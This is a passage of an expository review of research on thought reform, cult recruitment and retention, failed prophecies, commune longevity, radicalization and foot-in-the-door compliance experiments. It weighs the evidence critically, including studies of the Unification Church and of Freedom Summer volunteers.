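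Lifton called the typical phrase of loaded language a "thought-terminating cliché", and his main example is "bourgeois mentality". Reformers used it to dismiss a wish for self-expression, an interest in other ideas, or an attempt at balanced political judgment. If a prisoner said that a new tax was unfair to shopkeepers, a reformer could reply that he had a bourgeois mentality. The discussion would then be about the prisoner's character, and nobody would have to consider whether the tax was unfair.

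The words "progress", "liberation" and "proletarian standpoint" always implied approval, while "capitalist", "imperialist" and "exploiting classes" always implied disapproval. Vincent also had to accept that the people's standpoint "makes no distinction between news, information, and intelligence". Once he accepted this, he could no longer defend himself by saying that he had only told a friend the news.

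In Communist usage, "the people" excluded landlords and other enemies of the revolution. Vechten's group of European prisoners responded by pronouncing the word two ways, "people" and "peepul". Lifton saw this as a way to recover its ordinary meaning.

Lifton acknowledges that all groups have some language of this kind, so jargon alone does not identify a dangerous group. His evidence that such language narrows thought is testimony. For example, a Chinese student he calls Mr Hu said that using the same pattern of words for so long made him feel "chained". Lifton did not test whether people reasoned worse in the official phrases than in plain words. A researcher could test this by asking members the same question in both forms.

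### The dispute over brainwashing in religious groups

The psychologist Margaret Singer was the most prominent critic to apply Lifton's ideas to new religious movements, whose members had joined without physical force. In a 1979 article (quoted in Langone, 2005), she reported interviewing nearly 300 people who were in such groups or had left them. She found their accounts strikingly similar, and argued that the groups used social and psychological pressures that amounted to conditioning, narrowing members' attention, limiting their relationships and teaching them to distrust reasoning.

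The dispute had practical consequences. Barker describes attempts to pass laws that would let courts give parents custody of their adult children. Some families hired "deprogrammers", who kidnapped members and held them until they renounced their faith. Lifton wrote in 1989 that deprogrammers were using his chapter on the eight themes, and that he had heard of cult leaders studying it to distance their groups from the description. He considered thought reform one of the marks of a cult, along with a worshipped leader and the exploitation of members.

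In the mid-1980s Singer chaired an American Psychological Association task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. The association's board for social and ethical responsibility rejected the task force's report in May 1987, saying that it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. The board also said that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue. People who cite the decision as proof that brainwashing does not exist therefore claim too much, as do those who cite the report as if the association had endorsed it.

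The critics Barker lists include the sociologists James Richardson and Thomas Robbins, and Robbins's co-author Dick Anthony. They argued that Lifton and Schein had studied small, unrepresentative samples and had mostly found prisoners who complied without lasting conversion. They doubted that a weekend of lectures and affection could overpower anyone when chains and years in a cell had produced so few converts. The critics also pointed out that many recruits were actively looking for a new way of life, and that most people who met these movements never joined or soon left.

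These objections are strong against the idea of an irresistible technique, but weaker against the claim that some methods make joining or staying more likely. If a method raised the share of visitors who joined from 2% to 10%, nine in ten would still not join, but most of those who did would not have joined without it.

Langone, a psychologist critical of cults, replied that the sociologists had attacked an extreme version of the theory. He accepted that some campaigners described members as robots, but said most clinicians thought the person and the group both contributed. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, who began defending the concept of brainwashing in 1997, argued that it explains why some committed members find it hard to leave, not how groups recruit. The high dropout rate among newcomers therefore does not refute his version. Testing it requires evidence about long-standing members,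 and much of that evidence comes from people who have left.

### Whether former members are reliable witnesses

Much of the evidence for the brainwashing theory came from former members who had gone through deprogramming. Several studies that Barker reviewed found that these people condemned their old groups considerably more than members who had left on their own did.

Langone's comparison of two surveys shows how much surveys can differ in which former members they include. Flo Conway, Jim Siegelman and a colleague published one in 1986, and Langone published the other in 1992. Both used "snowball" sampling, in which contacts and respondents pass the survey on to others.

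| | 1986 survey | 1992 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Former members | 426 | just over 300 |
| Groups they came from | 48 | 101 |
| Deprogrammed | 70% | 13% |
| From the Unification Church | 44% | 5% |
| Average age at joining | 21 | 24.8 |
| Average years in the group | 2.7 | 6.7 |

The effect on the results could be large. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of deprogrammed members and 20% of all others say their group brainwashed them. Then 62% of the first sample would say so, compared with about 28% of the second, even though the rates for deprogrammed members and for others are the same in both samples.

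Langone thinks his own side generalised too much from one group. In the late 1970s and 1980s, many of the families who sought help had children in the Unification Church, whose recruitment centre at Boonville, California, was unusually systematic. Parents and some professionals took it as the model for cults in general. He believes their views changed mainly because people who came for help later had walked out of many different groups that worked in other ways.

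Several things could explain why deprogrammed members were more likely to condemn their groups. Deprogrammers often taught people that they had been brainwashed, and accepting this could also help someone forgive the relatives who had arranged the kidnapping. Families may also have been more willing to pay for a deprogramming when the group really was harmful. People who left by themselves may have had milder experiences, or may play down the harm because they had stayed for years. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare people who left the same group at about the same time but in different ways.

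Former members' accounts are better evidence of what happened in a group than of why people stayed. If a woman says that she slept four hours a night or that leaders read her letters, other members can confirm or deny it. Her belief that this is why she stayed is a theory, and people who slept just as little but left after a month are evidence against it.

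## Field studies that counted who joined and who left

Former members who describe a group's methods cannot say how many other people met the same methods and walked away. To count them, a researcher has to track everyone who comes into contact with the group, starting before anyone knows who will join. Few researchers have done this. Most of those who came close studied the Unification Church, which the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon founded in 1954, because it recruited openly and eventually let sociologists in.

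### Lofland's fieldwork in California

The model of seven conditions was based on John Lofland's observation of the church's first American followers in the early 1960s. According to Patheos' *The Little Cult that Could Part 1*, a blog history of the research, the missionary who led the group was glad to have academic attention and invited the researchers in. The converts lived together, so Lofland and Stark could watch how each person's behaviour changed over time. They also interviewed converts' relatives and workmates, leaders of the churches that converts had left, and people who had almost converted but backed out.

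The researchers saw some people hesitate before anyone knew the outcome, but they did not count everyone who heard the group's message.

Lofland and Stark doubted that the doctrine had any special appeal to the people who accepted it. They thought the group had few advantages over other unusual religions beyond being there to make its case, form friendships and keep people in close contact with members. If they were right, some converts might have joined a rival group that met them first.

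### Barker's study of workshop guests

Eileen Barker's study of the British church did include a count. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) says the idea for the study came from a member with a history degree from Cambridge. He was worried that another sociologist was about to give a paper on the church based only on press reports and the story of one unhappy former member. Barker replied that the sociologist had little choice, since the church did not let researchers in. The member then asked whether she would study it if she had access.

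Barker and the church took about two years to agree on terms. She insisted on independent funding, which she got from Britain's Social Science Research Council, and on a complete list of British members. The church feared that reporters or deprogrammers would get hold of the list, so it gave her everyone's dates of birth and joining but not their full names. With the list she could choose interviewees at random instead of meeting only people the church picked.

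Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. She also gave questionnaires to members and to comparison groups outside the church. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists 224 British members, 217 people who had attended workshops and 1,621 who had applied to attend one.

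Barker's presence affected the members she lived with. They could tell her about doubts they could not raise with outsiders, whom they thought of as satanic, or with one another, since a fellow member might feel obliged to report them. Some may have stayed or left because of these conversations, but the conversations can hardly have changed her main result, which covers far more people than she could have lived with.

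The workshops put guests under steady pressure. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Barker's book about the study, describes how members surrounded guests with affection, never left them alone, gave them no time to think and held back important facts about the church. Members in Liverpool told Barker she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco they gave her a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". The psychiatrist Marc Galanter, who observed an American workshop, noted that leaders discouraged conversation that strayed from the theme. They also put enough members in each small discussion group to control it.

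Sexton reports that 18% of the American members in Barker's study said they found out only after joining that the group was Moon's church.

Barker followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did left by their own choice within two years, so fewer than 5% of guests were still members after two years. Sexton puts this share at 4%. Some writers say that 8% of guests joined for more than a week, which may be lower than 10% because a few joiners left within days.

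The count is strong evidence for Barker's conclusion that the church's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible. It is less useful against the common belief that it takes brainwashing to make someone leave organized religion for a cult. Richardson's *A critique of brainwashing claims* reports a poll of 1,000 New York residents in which 43% agreed with that belief. To test it, a researcher would have to look for people who joined without going through anything like a workshop.

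### How strong pressure can produce few members

People usually became full members through several smaller decisions. The New York Review of Books describes a young man named Chris who went to dinner with members in California, then went to their camp, and was a full-time member within about six weeks. By then he was selling flowers on the streets of Berkeley and telling buyers that the money was for deprived children.

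Suppose joining takes six decisions: accepting a dinner invitation, going away for a weekend, staying for a week, staying for three weeks, moving in, and remaining for two years. If 60% of people continue at each step, 4.7% get through all six (0.6⁶). The table shows how many people out of 1,000 would remain at other rates. All the rates are invented.

| Share who continue at each step | Left after one step | Left after three steps | Left after six steps |
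|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 125 | 16 |
| 60% | 600 | 216 | 47 |
| 70% | 700 | 343 | 118 |
| 80% | 800 | 512 | 262 |

A group can therefore persuade most people at every step and still end up with very few of them. Small improvements at each step also compound. If new methods raise the share who continue from 50% to 60%, the number who reach the end nearly triples.

Real recruits do not all have the same chance of continuing. Guests with no interest in the church probably leave first, so the share who continue should rise at later steps even if the pressure stays the same. Counts of people at each step cannot show how much of that rise comes from the group's growing influence and how much from uninterested guests having already left.

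### Is 4% a low number?

Langone, the psychologist who defended a moderate version of the brainwashing theory, thinks almost 4% is remarkably high. He compares it with the evangelist Billy Graham's mass meetings, where only about 1% of the audience came forward to commit themselves to Christ. Those people then went home to their families and jobs, while Barker's 4% had given up ordinary life to work for the church full time. Many of the 4% had first attended a single short workshop.

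The objection works well against the claim that Barker's figures show the workshops hardly worked. One guest in 25 spent the next two years as a missionary, which few weekend events of any kind achieve.

But the two percentages start from different crowds. Many people at a Graham meeting were already committed Christians and had no reason to come forward. Barker's guests had applied to spend days with an unfamiliar religious group, so they were probably more curious, more religious or less settled than most people their age. If only one in 50 of the people whom members approached ever went to a workshop, two-year members would be 0.08% of those approached. (The one in 50 is invented.)

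The 4% figure also doesn't tell us how much the workshop itself influenced people to join. Some guests may have already wanted a communal religious life and would have joined after an honest afternoon's talk. A trial could have separated the two explanations by randomly assigning half of the applicants to the usual workshop and half to a plain account of the church's beliefs and demands, but nobody ran one.

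The 4% figure also doesn't explain why some guests joined and others went home. Answering that requires comparing the two groups.

### How joiners differed from other people

According to Sexton's summary, Barker found in this comparison that about two-thirds of the Western members were men, and most were middle-class people in their twenties. They were no less educated than non-members and no more likely to be mentally ill. They generally did not come from unhappy homes, and Barker thought a happy family background could even make a person more likely to join. Many had had a dip in happiness and self-confidence later in life than most people do. In most other respects, the British members were more like the British comparison group than like members in America or the rest of Europe.

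Barker asked members, people who had nearly joined and everybody else what their ideals in life had been when they met the church. This question separated the three groups better than any other. Members were especially likely to choose the answer that they had wanted "something" but did not know what. People who gave answers such as success in a career were less likely to be members.

A person with a definite aim may well be harder to recruit, because they can ask whether the group would help them achieve it. But members were recalling their state of mind before they joined, and Barker notes that most people's accounts of their conversion become more selective with time.

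A survey of American members has the same weakness. Galanter, Rabkin and colleagues (1979), in *The "Moonies"*, questioned 237 members and found they scored below people of the same age and sex on a scale of well-being. The members said they had been much more distressed before their conversion. They may have been right, but the researchers had not questioned them before they joined.

These results conflict with the common view that recruits are unusually easy to lead. According to Sexton, Barker found no strong sign that members were more suggestible than other people. Barker wrote in *The Making of a Moonie* that people who seemed likely to be especially vulnerable to persuasion were more common among the guests who did not join, or who joined and soon left.

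A guest who agrees with whoever is in the room will agree with the members one day and with their own parents the next. Being easy to persuade also doesn't give someone the persistence to stay for two years. The church needed people who could sell flowers for long hours, and it expelled some members for being lazy or disruptive, so Barker's count of who stayed partly reflects whom the church was willing to keep.

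### Outside ties among American guests

Isolation and suggestibility are separate possible reasons for joining. A guest from a happy family can still have few friends in the city where they now live. Galanter examined isolation more directly in *Psychological Induction into the Large-Group* (1980), using questionnaires from 104 guests at American workshops. The workshops ran in sequence, starting with a weekend and continuing for up to three weeks.

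About seven in ten guests left after the weekend, and 9% eventually joined. Barker calls these results remarkably similar to her own.

Galanter also compared people who left at different points. Guests who went home early tended to feel less close to the members and to accept less of the doctrine. Those who stayed for the longer workshops and then left were much more like the joiners in both respects. They differed from the joiners in feeling closer to people outside the group.

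Galanter's comparison is some of the most useful evidence for social embedding because the late leavers had nearly the same experience as the joiners. They liked the members and found much of the teaching believable, but they still went home. The married student whom Lofland and Stark described did the same, but he was a single case, and Galanter found the pattern by comparing groups.

The groups were very small, though. Nine per cent of 104 is nine people, and a few different answers from them could have changed the result. Joiners may also have reported weaker ties because they were already pulling away from old friends when they filled in the forms. Galanter also needed the church's permission to do the research. Langone, in *Research on Destructive Cults*, warns that studies of this kind can end up with a biased sample, and gives Galanter's work as an example.

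The agreement between Barker and Galanter is also narrower than it first seems, because both studied the same church at about the same time, and mostly young adults who could easily leave a job or a course. Another movement might keep far more or far fewer of its guests, and so might the same church in a decade when fewer people were curious about new religions.

### How members left

Most people who joined the Unification Church left on their own. Barker estimates that 30,000 or more people may have passed through the movement in the West during the 1970s, although it never had more than 10,000 full-time members there at once.

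This turnover misled people about the size of the church. When Barker said on the radio that the church had fewer than 150 members in Britain, indignant listeners rang the station. One of them, the chair of a group for worried parents, knew of hundreds of people who had joined. Both could have been right, since most of those who joined could have soon left.

The sociologist James Beckford put the losses even higher in *Cult Controversies* (1985), at about 75% of British recruits within a year. His figure is hard to reconcile with Barker's. If 100 of 1,000 guests joined and 75 of them left in the first year, only 25 would remain, fewer than the 40 who were still there after two years in London. Beckford may have counted some people who stayed only a few days as recruits, or looked at different years.

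Beckford also interviewed 26 former members, few of whom had left because they had stopped believing the doctrine. They complained of exhaustion, bad food, endless fund-raising, harsh leaders, and constant guilt. Most had long pushed their doubts aside. The decision to leave usually came suddenly, after a chance conversation, a bout of homesickness, or a few hours of unexpected freedom. The interviews were too few to show which reasons were most common in the church as a whole, but they show that a member could leave without first rejecting the doctrine.

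Many of the former members Beckford interviewed felt confused, ashamed or listless for six months or more after leaving, and nearly all had nightmares or other frightening experiences. Membership may therefore have done harm even where a high proportion of members left voluntarily.

Barker thinks that deprogramming often made things worse. Some parents paid kidnappers to take a son or daughter who would probably have left the church anyway. Many of these young people escaped and went back, more devoted than before and no longer trusting their families. Barker may be right but gives no figures. Parents may also have been most likely to pay when their child was unusually committed, and those members might have stayed even without the kidnapping.

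More recently, Barker has found that a large majority of the first generation of children raised in the movement have left it. They did not have to give up earlier beliefs to join, and many of their closest ties must have been to other members. Their leaving suggests that early teaching and friends inside the movement are not enough to hold someone.

### Volunteers for Freedom Summer

The best comparison outside religion comes from the American civil rights movement. In 1964 the Freedom Summer project brought volunteers, most of them white students from northern universities, to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in temporary schools. The work was obviously dangerous. Three of the project's workers, James Chaney, Andrew Goodman and Michael Schwerner, disappeared in June, and their murderers included members of the Ku Klux Klan.

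McAdam (1986), in *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism*, used the project's application forms to compare 720 applicants who went with 241 (about a quarter of the group) who did not turn up. They had all filled in the form before the summer began, so what happened in Mississippi could not influence their answers. This avoids the hindsight problem that affects Barker's question about ideals and Galanter's survey of members.

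The main differences were that the people who went belonged to more organizations, had already done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to others who were going. McAdam argues that strong belief in a cause makes a person willing to take part, but that earlier activism and supportive friends get them to act.

Everyone in his study had believed in the cause enough to apply, so belief was less likely to distinguish those who went from those who stayed at home. His results therefore cannot show that belief matters little. A comparison with students who never applied might have found a much larger difference in belief.

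The volunteers were well connected. Applicants who belonged to more organizations were more likely to go, whereas Galanter's guests were more likely to join if they had weaker ties outside the group. The two findings are compatible because what matters is how a person's friends view the next step. A student whose friends were all going to Mississippi had company and would have had to explain staying behind, while a workshop guest with close friends at home would have had to tell them why he was giving up his degree to sell flowers.

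There are two possible explanations for the link between earlier activism and going to Mississippi. Joining a picket line may have changed how students saw themselves, so that Mississippi seemed like the next step, as the slippery slope model predicts. Or the most determined students may have done more at every stage, including going to Mississippi. The application forms are not enough to separate these explanations, because they record what students had already done but not how determined they were beforehand.

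Gradual commitment and the pull of friends helped bring people into the Unification Church and volunteers to Mississippi to defend the right to vote, so neither is a sign that a cause is bad. Someone who wants to know whether a friend is joining something harmful has to look at what the group believes and does, and whether it tells newcomers the truth about itself.

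## Case histories of committed groups and of extremists

Barker and Galanter counted how many people joined a group and how many went home. Case histories describe how people who were already committed, sometimes for years, acted when a belief proved false or when the next step was violence. One of the most famous, a study of a flying saucer group near Chicago, now looks badly misleading.

### A failed prophecy in 1954

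In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife, believed that extraterrestrials were guiding her hand to write their messages. According to the messages, a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group along with several paid observers, all posing as believers.

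In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), three psychologists argued that a failed prediction can make believers more convinced. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) lists the five conditions the psychologists thought necessary. People must believe the prediction deeply and have acted on it in ways that are hard to undo. The prediction must be specific, the evidence against it must be undeniable, and the believers must support one another. People in this position should feel strong cognitive dissonance, which they could relieve by explaining the failure away and then winning converts whose agreement would make the explanation easier to accept.

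According to the book, Martin's group did both. No saucer came, and early on the 21st she received a message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members who had been turning reporters away now contacted the press themselves. The psychologists blamed the group's later break-up on outside events. Martin fled Chicago because she feared being sent to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads had to fight for custody of their children.

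### What the psychologists' own notes show

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and UFO magazines of the time, and concluded that the book's main claims are false.

The group had been looking for converts for months. From April 1954, Martin's messages included instructions to spread the news. In August, Charles Laughead sent editors and publishers a warning about the flood. The psychologists wrote that apparently none of them printed it, but *Roundhouse* magazine did in September and ran a sequel in October. The psychologists' own notes describe Laughead and others telling five teenage boys that only 144,000 people would be saved, in "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids".

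They also interpreted similar events differently. They counted early December as a period of little recruiting, although Martin spent over an hour then explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot. On 18 December, after the saucers had missed a first appointment, she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and they cited this as evidence of how much effort she was now putting into recruiting.

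Belief in the prophecy did not last long. An observer who arrived on Christmas Day saw no recruiting and nobody willing to lead. In 1955 Martin told a magazine editor that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She later channelled messages under the name Sister Thedra for new followers, who collected her teachings in 24 volumes. None of the volumes defends the flood prophecy or the message that cancelled it.

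The observers also influenced the group they were studying. They and the authors made up a third of it, according to *Alarm Bells Went Off*, a news article in The Debrief about Kelly's research. One observer invented a dream about being rescued from a flood, and Martin took it as independent confirmation. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him he was God's favourite son.

On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help, and Laughead replied that he had given up nearly everything and could not let himself doubt. Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and began to write the message that explained why the prophecy had not come true.

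Laughead had just lost his job over his beliefs, and dissonance theory would predict his reply. But he was speaking to Riecken, whom he thought spiritually important and who had begged him for reassurance. No one can know what he or Martin would have said without Riecken there.

In 1955 Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly treats this as backtracking, but it could also be an attempt to save the prophecy by reinterpreting it as a claim nobody can check. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly pays too little attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' belief in UFOs deepened. He also doubts that the study's flaws damage the idea of cognitive dissonance as much as they damage the study itself. Psychologists have since tested that idea in laboratories.

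Kelly anticipates the first objection. Festinger and his colleagues did not expect the Millerites, American Christians who believed Jesus would return in 1844, to give up Christianity when he failed to appear. By the same standard, Martin had to give up only her belief in the predicted flood. Both sides can be right, because she dropped a dated prediction and kept her faith in its source. Families who hope a failed prediction will bring a relative home have more reason to worry about that lasting faith than about the prediction itself.

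### Whether groups outlive a failed prophecy

Scholars of religion had doubted the claim about recruiting long before Kelly. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, noted that later researchers had failed to confirm it. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) objected that scholars had come to judge the whole 1956 study by that one claim.

Melton still accepted that groups survive failed predictions. A prediction is usually only one of many beliefs that members share, and friendships also connect them. Members rarely admit that a prediction failed. They decide that they misunderstood it and that the event took place invisibly, on a spiritual level. The table shows four of Melton's cases and the sect that Balch and colleagues studied.

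| Group | Failed prediction | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of Joanna Southcott, England, 1814 | At 64 she would bear a holy child, Shiloh | She died; most followers accepted that the child had gone straight to heaven |
| Millerites, United States, 1844 | Christ would return | Some left; others decided he had entered a new part of the heavenly temple, and became the Seventh-day Adventists |
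| A Pentecostal church, United States | Nuclear war | Members decided that God had been testing them, and did not seek converts |
| Universal Link, Britain and elsewhere, 1967 | A visible revelation involving atomic energy | Members said that it had happened spiritually; recruiting did not noticeably increase |
| A Baha'i sect in Montana, 1980 | Nuclear war | Two out-of-state branches disbanded; the leaders made 19 more predictions by 1995 |

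Even a group that survives can lose members while it waits. Balch reports in *When the Bombs Drop* that 135 members of the Pentecostal church entered fallout shelters and 103 stayed for the full 42 days, so nearly a quarter left before their prophet told them to.

Leaders and followers in the Montana sect reacted differently to failed predictions. The founder, Leland Jensen, and his deputy, Neal Chase, behaved much as Festinger's theory predicts. After each failure they issued press releases, urged members to recruit, and argued that they had been right. In October 1994, after a long run of failures, Chase claimed "a 100 percent track record".

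Ordinary members mostly did not react this way. Balch and colleagues, who observed the sect at intervals for 16 years, found that members learned to hedge before each date and make excuses after it, which let them get on with their lives while still professing loyalty to Jensen. By 1986 the sect had dismantled its fallout shelters, so members lost much less when a date failed than they had in 1980. Membership counts would not have shown this change, because people stayed in the sect but stopped risking much on its predictions.

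Dawson also concluded in a 1999 review that many groups survive a failed prophecy. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2023), Kelly attributes this conclusion to survivorship bias, because groups that still exist are easier to find and study than those that have dissolved. If 70 of 100 groups dissolve after a failed prophecy, and researchers find 80% of the surviving groups but only 10% of the dissolved ones, their sample will contain 24 surviving groups and seven dissolved ones. They would conclude that 77% of groups survive, when only 30% did.

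Kelly also disputes the cases themselves. Kelly finds that two of the five groups Melton used as examples of survival collapsed immediately, another lost much of its membership, and nobody can verify what happened to a fourth. Dawson counted a Canadian group as a survivor even though his own source said it was defunct.

These corrections badly weaken the claim that groups generally survive failed prophecies. They do not show that failed prophecies cause groups to collapse, because small groups often collapse anyway. Kelly cites the historian Greg Eghigian, who found that some local flying saucer groups of the period lasted only a few months. To measure the effect of a failed prophecy, researchers would have to compare groups that experienced one with similar groups that never set a date.

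The same problem affects Kelly's finding that groups do better when they base a prophecy on the Bible than when they base it on a leader's revelations. Bible-based groups may also have been larger or older to begin with. The finding is still plausible, since a group can blame a failed prophecy on a misreading and keep its faith in the Bible, whereas a failed revelation counts against the leader who claimed it.

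### Whether costly demands hold a group together

Laughead had lost his job, and Jensen's followers had built shelters. If sacrifices like these make it harder to leave, more demanding groups should last longer. In *Commitment and Community* (1972), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter tested this on 30 American communes founded between 1780 and 1860. The nine that lasted at least 25 years were more likely than the rest to make members hand over their property, give up ordinary pleasures and submit to criticism from fellow members.

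Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, examined 83 nineteenth-century American communes, 30 religious and 53 secular, to test the theory of costly signalling. According to this theory, demands such as fasting or celibacy put off people who want the benefits of a group without the work, so those who remain can trust one another. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but they found no such relationship among secular communes.

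Religious communes also lasted longer overall. In an earlier count of 200 communes, Sosis found that 39% of the religious ones still existed 20 years after their founding, compared with 6% of the secular ones. One possible reason is that members of a secular commune can ask whether a ban on coffee does any good and drop it if it doesn't, while members who think God forbids coffee have no similar test.

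The link between demands and survival has several possible explanations. Sacrifice may change how members see the group, or it may merely drive away the half-hearted, as costly signalling implies. Communes that lasted for decades also had more time to make rules and leave records of them. Researchers cannot tell from historical records which of these explanations are right, because no commune assigned its rules at random.

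The advantage of religion may not hold for more recent communes. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) followed 454 modern American communes from 1995 and, unlike most earlier studies, took other characteristics into account. Population, age and land ownership had significant direct effects on whether a commune survived, but religion did not. Religion could still matter indirectly, for instance if religious communes are more likely to buy land or to survive their first years.

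A commune can also last a long time if it loses most of its members every few years but replaces them, as the Unification Church did in the 1970s.

### Databases and timelines of extremists

The largest American collection of data on individual extremists is Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States (PIRUS), which a team at the University of Maryland compiles from public sources. It covers people who have radicalized in the United States since 1948 and includes both violent and nonviolent extremists.

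PIRUS includes both violent and nonviolent extremists, so researchers can compare them. LaFree and colleagues (2018) compared about 1,500 people in *Correlates of Violent Political Extremism in the United States*. The violent extremists were more likely to have unstable work, radical friends, a criminal record or a history of mental illness. Part of the difference in mental illness may come from the reporting, since journalists look harder for signs of it in someone who has killed.

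Collections of this kind are good evidence that cases vary. Jensen, Atwell Seate and James (2020), in *Radicalization to Violence*, examined 56 detailed life histories from the same project and found several combinations of conditions that led to violence. All of them included a sense that the person's community was a victim and a deep change in how the person interpreted events. This result fits theories with many routes, such as McCauley and Moskalenko's, better than it fits Moghaddam's staircase.

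Timelines can test the order of events more directly. Klausen and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Behavioral Model of "Homegrown" Radicalization Trajectories*, used public records to date the observable behaviour of American jihadists, instead of relying on what offenders later said they had felt. Such dates could reveal clear exceptions that would refute a fixed sequence such as Moghaddam's.

The length of radicalization is harder to measure, because researchers have to choose when it began. If a man starts to pray more often in 2004, watches his first jihadist video in 2008 and is arrested in 2009, his radicalization took five years counting from the prayer or one year counting from the video. Investigators who know about the arrest may be tempted to choose the prayer, although most people who start to pray more often probably never radicalize.

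PIRUS cannot show how likely any of these steps is to lead to violence, because it includes only people whom the authorities or the press noticed. It leaves out people who watched the same videos and lost interest.

### People who stopped short

Some researchers have studied people who radicalized only partway. Simi and Windisch (2020), in *Why Radicalization Fails*, used life-history interviews with 91 former extremists in North America to ask why such people do not go on to mass killing. Many had been violent, so their radicalization had "failed" only in that it stopped short of mass killing.

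The interviewees gave both moral and practical reasons for stopping short of mass murder. Some were troubled by the idea of killing strangers or children. Others thought a massacre would damage the cause, or preferred to fight enemies face to face. Quarrels inside the group, jobs, families and prison also used up energy. A person can therefore decline to commit mass murder without rejecting the beliefs that might justify it.

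People gave these reasons years later, after leaving, when a moral objection may have been easier to admit than fear or laziness. The interviews also include no comparable group of mass killers. Some killers may have had the same doubts and quarrels and gone ahead anyway.

In *What Factors Cause Youth to Reject Violent Extremism?*, Cragin and colleagues (2015) studied people much further from violence. They surveyed 600 Palestinians aged 18 to 30 in three West Bank cities and found that family influenced attitudes towards non-violence more than friends did. This fits the idea that relatives can hold a person back. But most of the 600 would never have joined an armed group, and opposing violence in an interview is easier than turning down a recruiter who is also a friend.

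*The 3T model of military veteran radicalization and extremism* (Atuel and Castro, 2025) compares 30 American veterans who had committed or planned extremist violence with 30 civilians who had done the same, and with ten veterans who had resisted radicalization. It uses court transcripts and interviews, including accounts from relatives, friends and others who had known the subjects at different stages of life. The findings therefore depend less on the offenders' own accounts, although the relatives also knew the outcome.

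The violent veterans and violent civilians shared three kinds of risk: they had learned prejudice from other people, been through trauma or hardship, and struggled with major changes in their lives. Military service alone therefore cannot explain the veterans' violence.

Prejudice may also come before service. Atuel and Castro describe a study from the end of the Second World War in which researchers interviewed 150 white Army veterans in Chicago for almost eight hours each. The men most hostile to Jews and Black people had held stereotypes about both groups before enlisting. They also expected to become poorer and thought the government was doing too little for veterans. Recruiters who offered such men someone to blame would have been building on a belief the men already held.

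The ten veterans who resisted had rejected the prejudice around them, dealt with their trauma and found ways through the changes in their lives. These strategies are nearly the reverse of the three risks. It is hard to tell whether they protected the men, or whether "overcame adversity" partly describes someone who did not turn violent. The sample is also very small. Even if all ten had used a particular strategy, the true share among similar veterans could plausibly be as low as 70%, and if 70% of the violent veterans had tried it too, there would be little evidence that it protected anyone.

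## Experiments on small requests and growing commitment

McAdam could not tell from the application forms whether earlier activism had changed the Freedom Summer volunteers or whether they had been more determined from the start. Researchers can separate these explanations in an experiment by choosing at random who receives a small request. In the 1960s psychologists began to report that agreeing to a small request makes people more willing to agree to a large one, which they call the foot-in-the-door effect.

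### Freedman and Fraser's two experiments

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the original experiments in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). In one, a man telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked them eight questions about the soaps they used. Three days later he rang again and asked if five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards and listing every household product. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of women who received only the second call.

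Doing the favour seems to have mattered more than promising it or knowing the caller. In one other group, women agreed to answer questions that the caller then never asked, and 33% of them later accepted the visit. In another, women only heard about the caller's organisation, and 28% accepted. Each group had just 36 women, so the differences between 22%, 28% and 33% could easily be chance.

The same man made both calls, so some women may have felt obliged to him. Freedman and Fraser dealt with this in their other experiment by sending a different person, from a different organisation, to make the large request. They first asked householders to sign a petition or display a small sign, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, the second visitor asked to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn.

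| First request | Share who agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|
| Display a small sign about safe driving | 76% |
| Sign a petition about safe driving | 48% |
| Display a small sign about keeping California beautiful | 48% |
| Sign a petition about keeping California beautiful | 47% |
| None | 17% |

A petition about California's beauty nearly tripled the number of people who accepted a road sign. Caring more about road safety can't explain that increase, though it could explain the 76%. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a small favour may come to see themselves as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". According to this self-perception explanation, people work out their own attitudes partly from what they have done, much as they would judge somebody else.

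If the explanation is right, refusing a request should make people less helpful afterwards. A telephone experiment in *To comply or not comply* tested this by asking 30 people to answer eight questions and 32 others to answer 50, a request almost nobody would accept. A different organisation then asked both groups, and people who had received no earlier call, to answer 30 questions. Compared with the people who had received no earlier call, those first asked eight questions agreed more often and those first asked 50 agreed less often.

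### How well the effect has held up

Later experiments mostly found much weaker effects. Dillard and colleagues (1984) combined the results in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* and found a correlation of 0.17 between receiving a small first request and granting the large one, even under the best conditions. If half of participants agree to the large request overall, a correlation of 0.17 means that about 59% of those who received the small request first agree, compared with about 42% of those who did not. The 76% and 17% in Freedman and Fraser's experiment correspond to a correlation of about 0.6.

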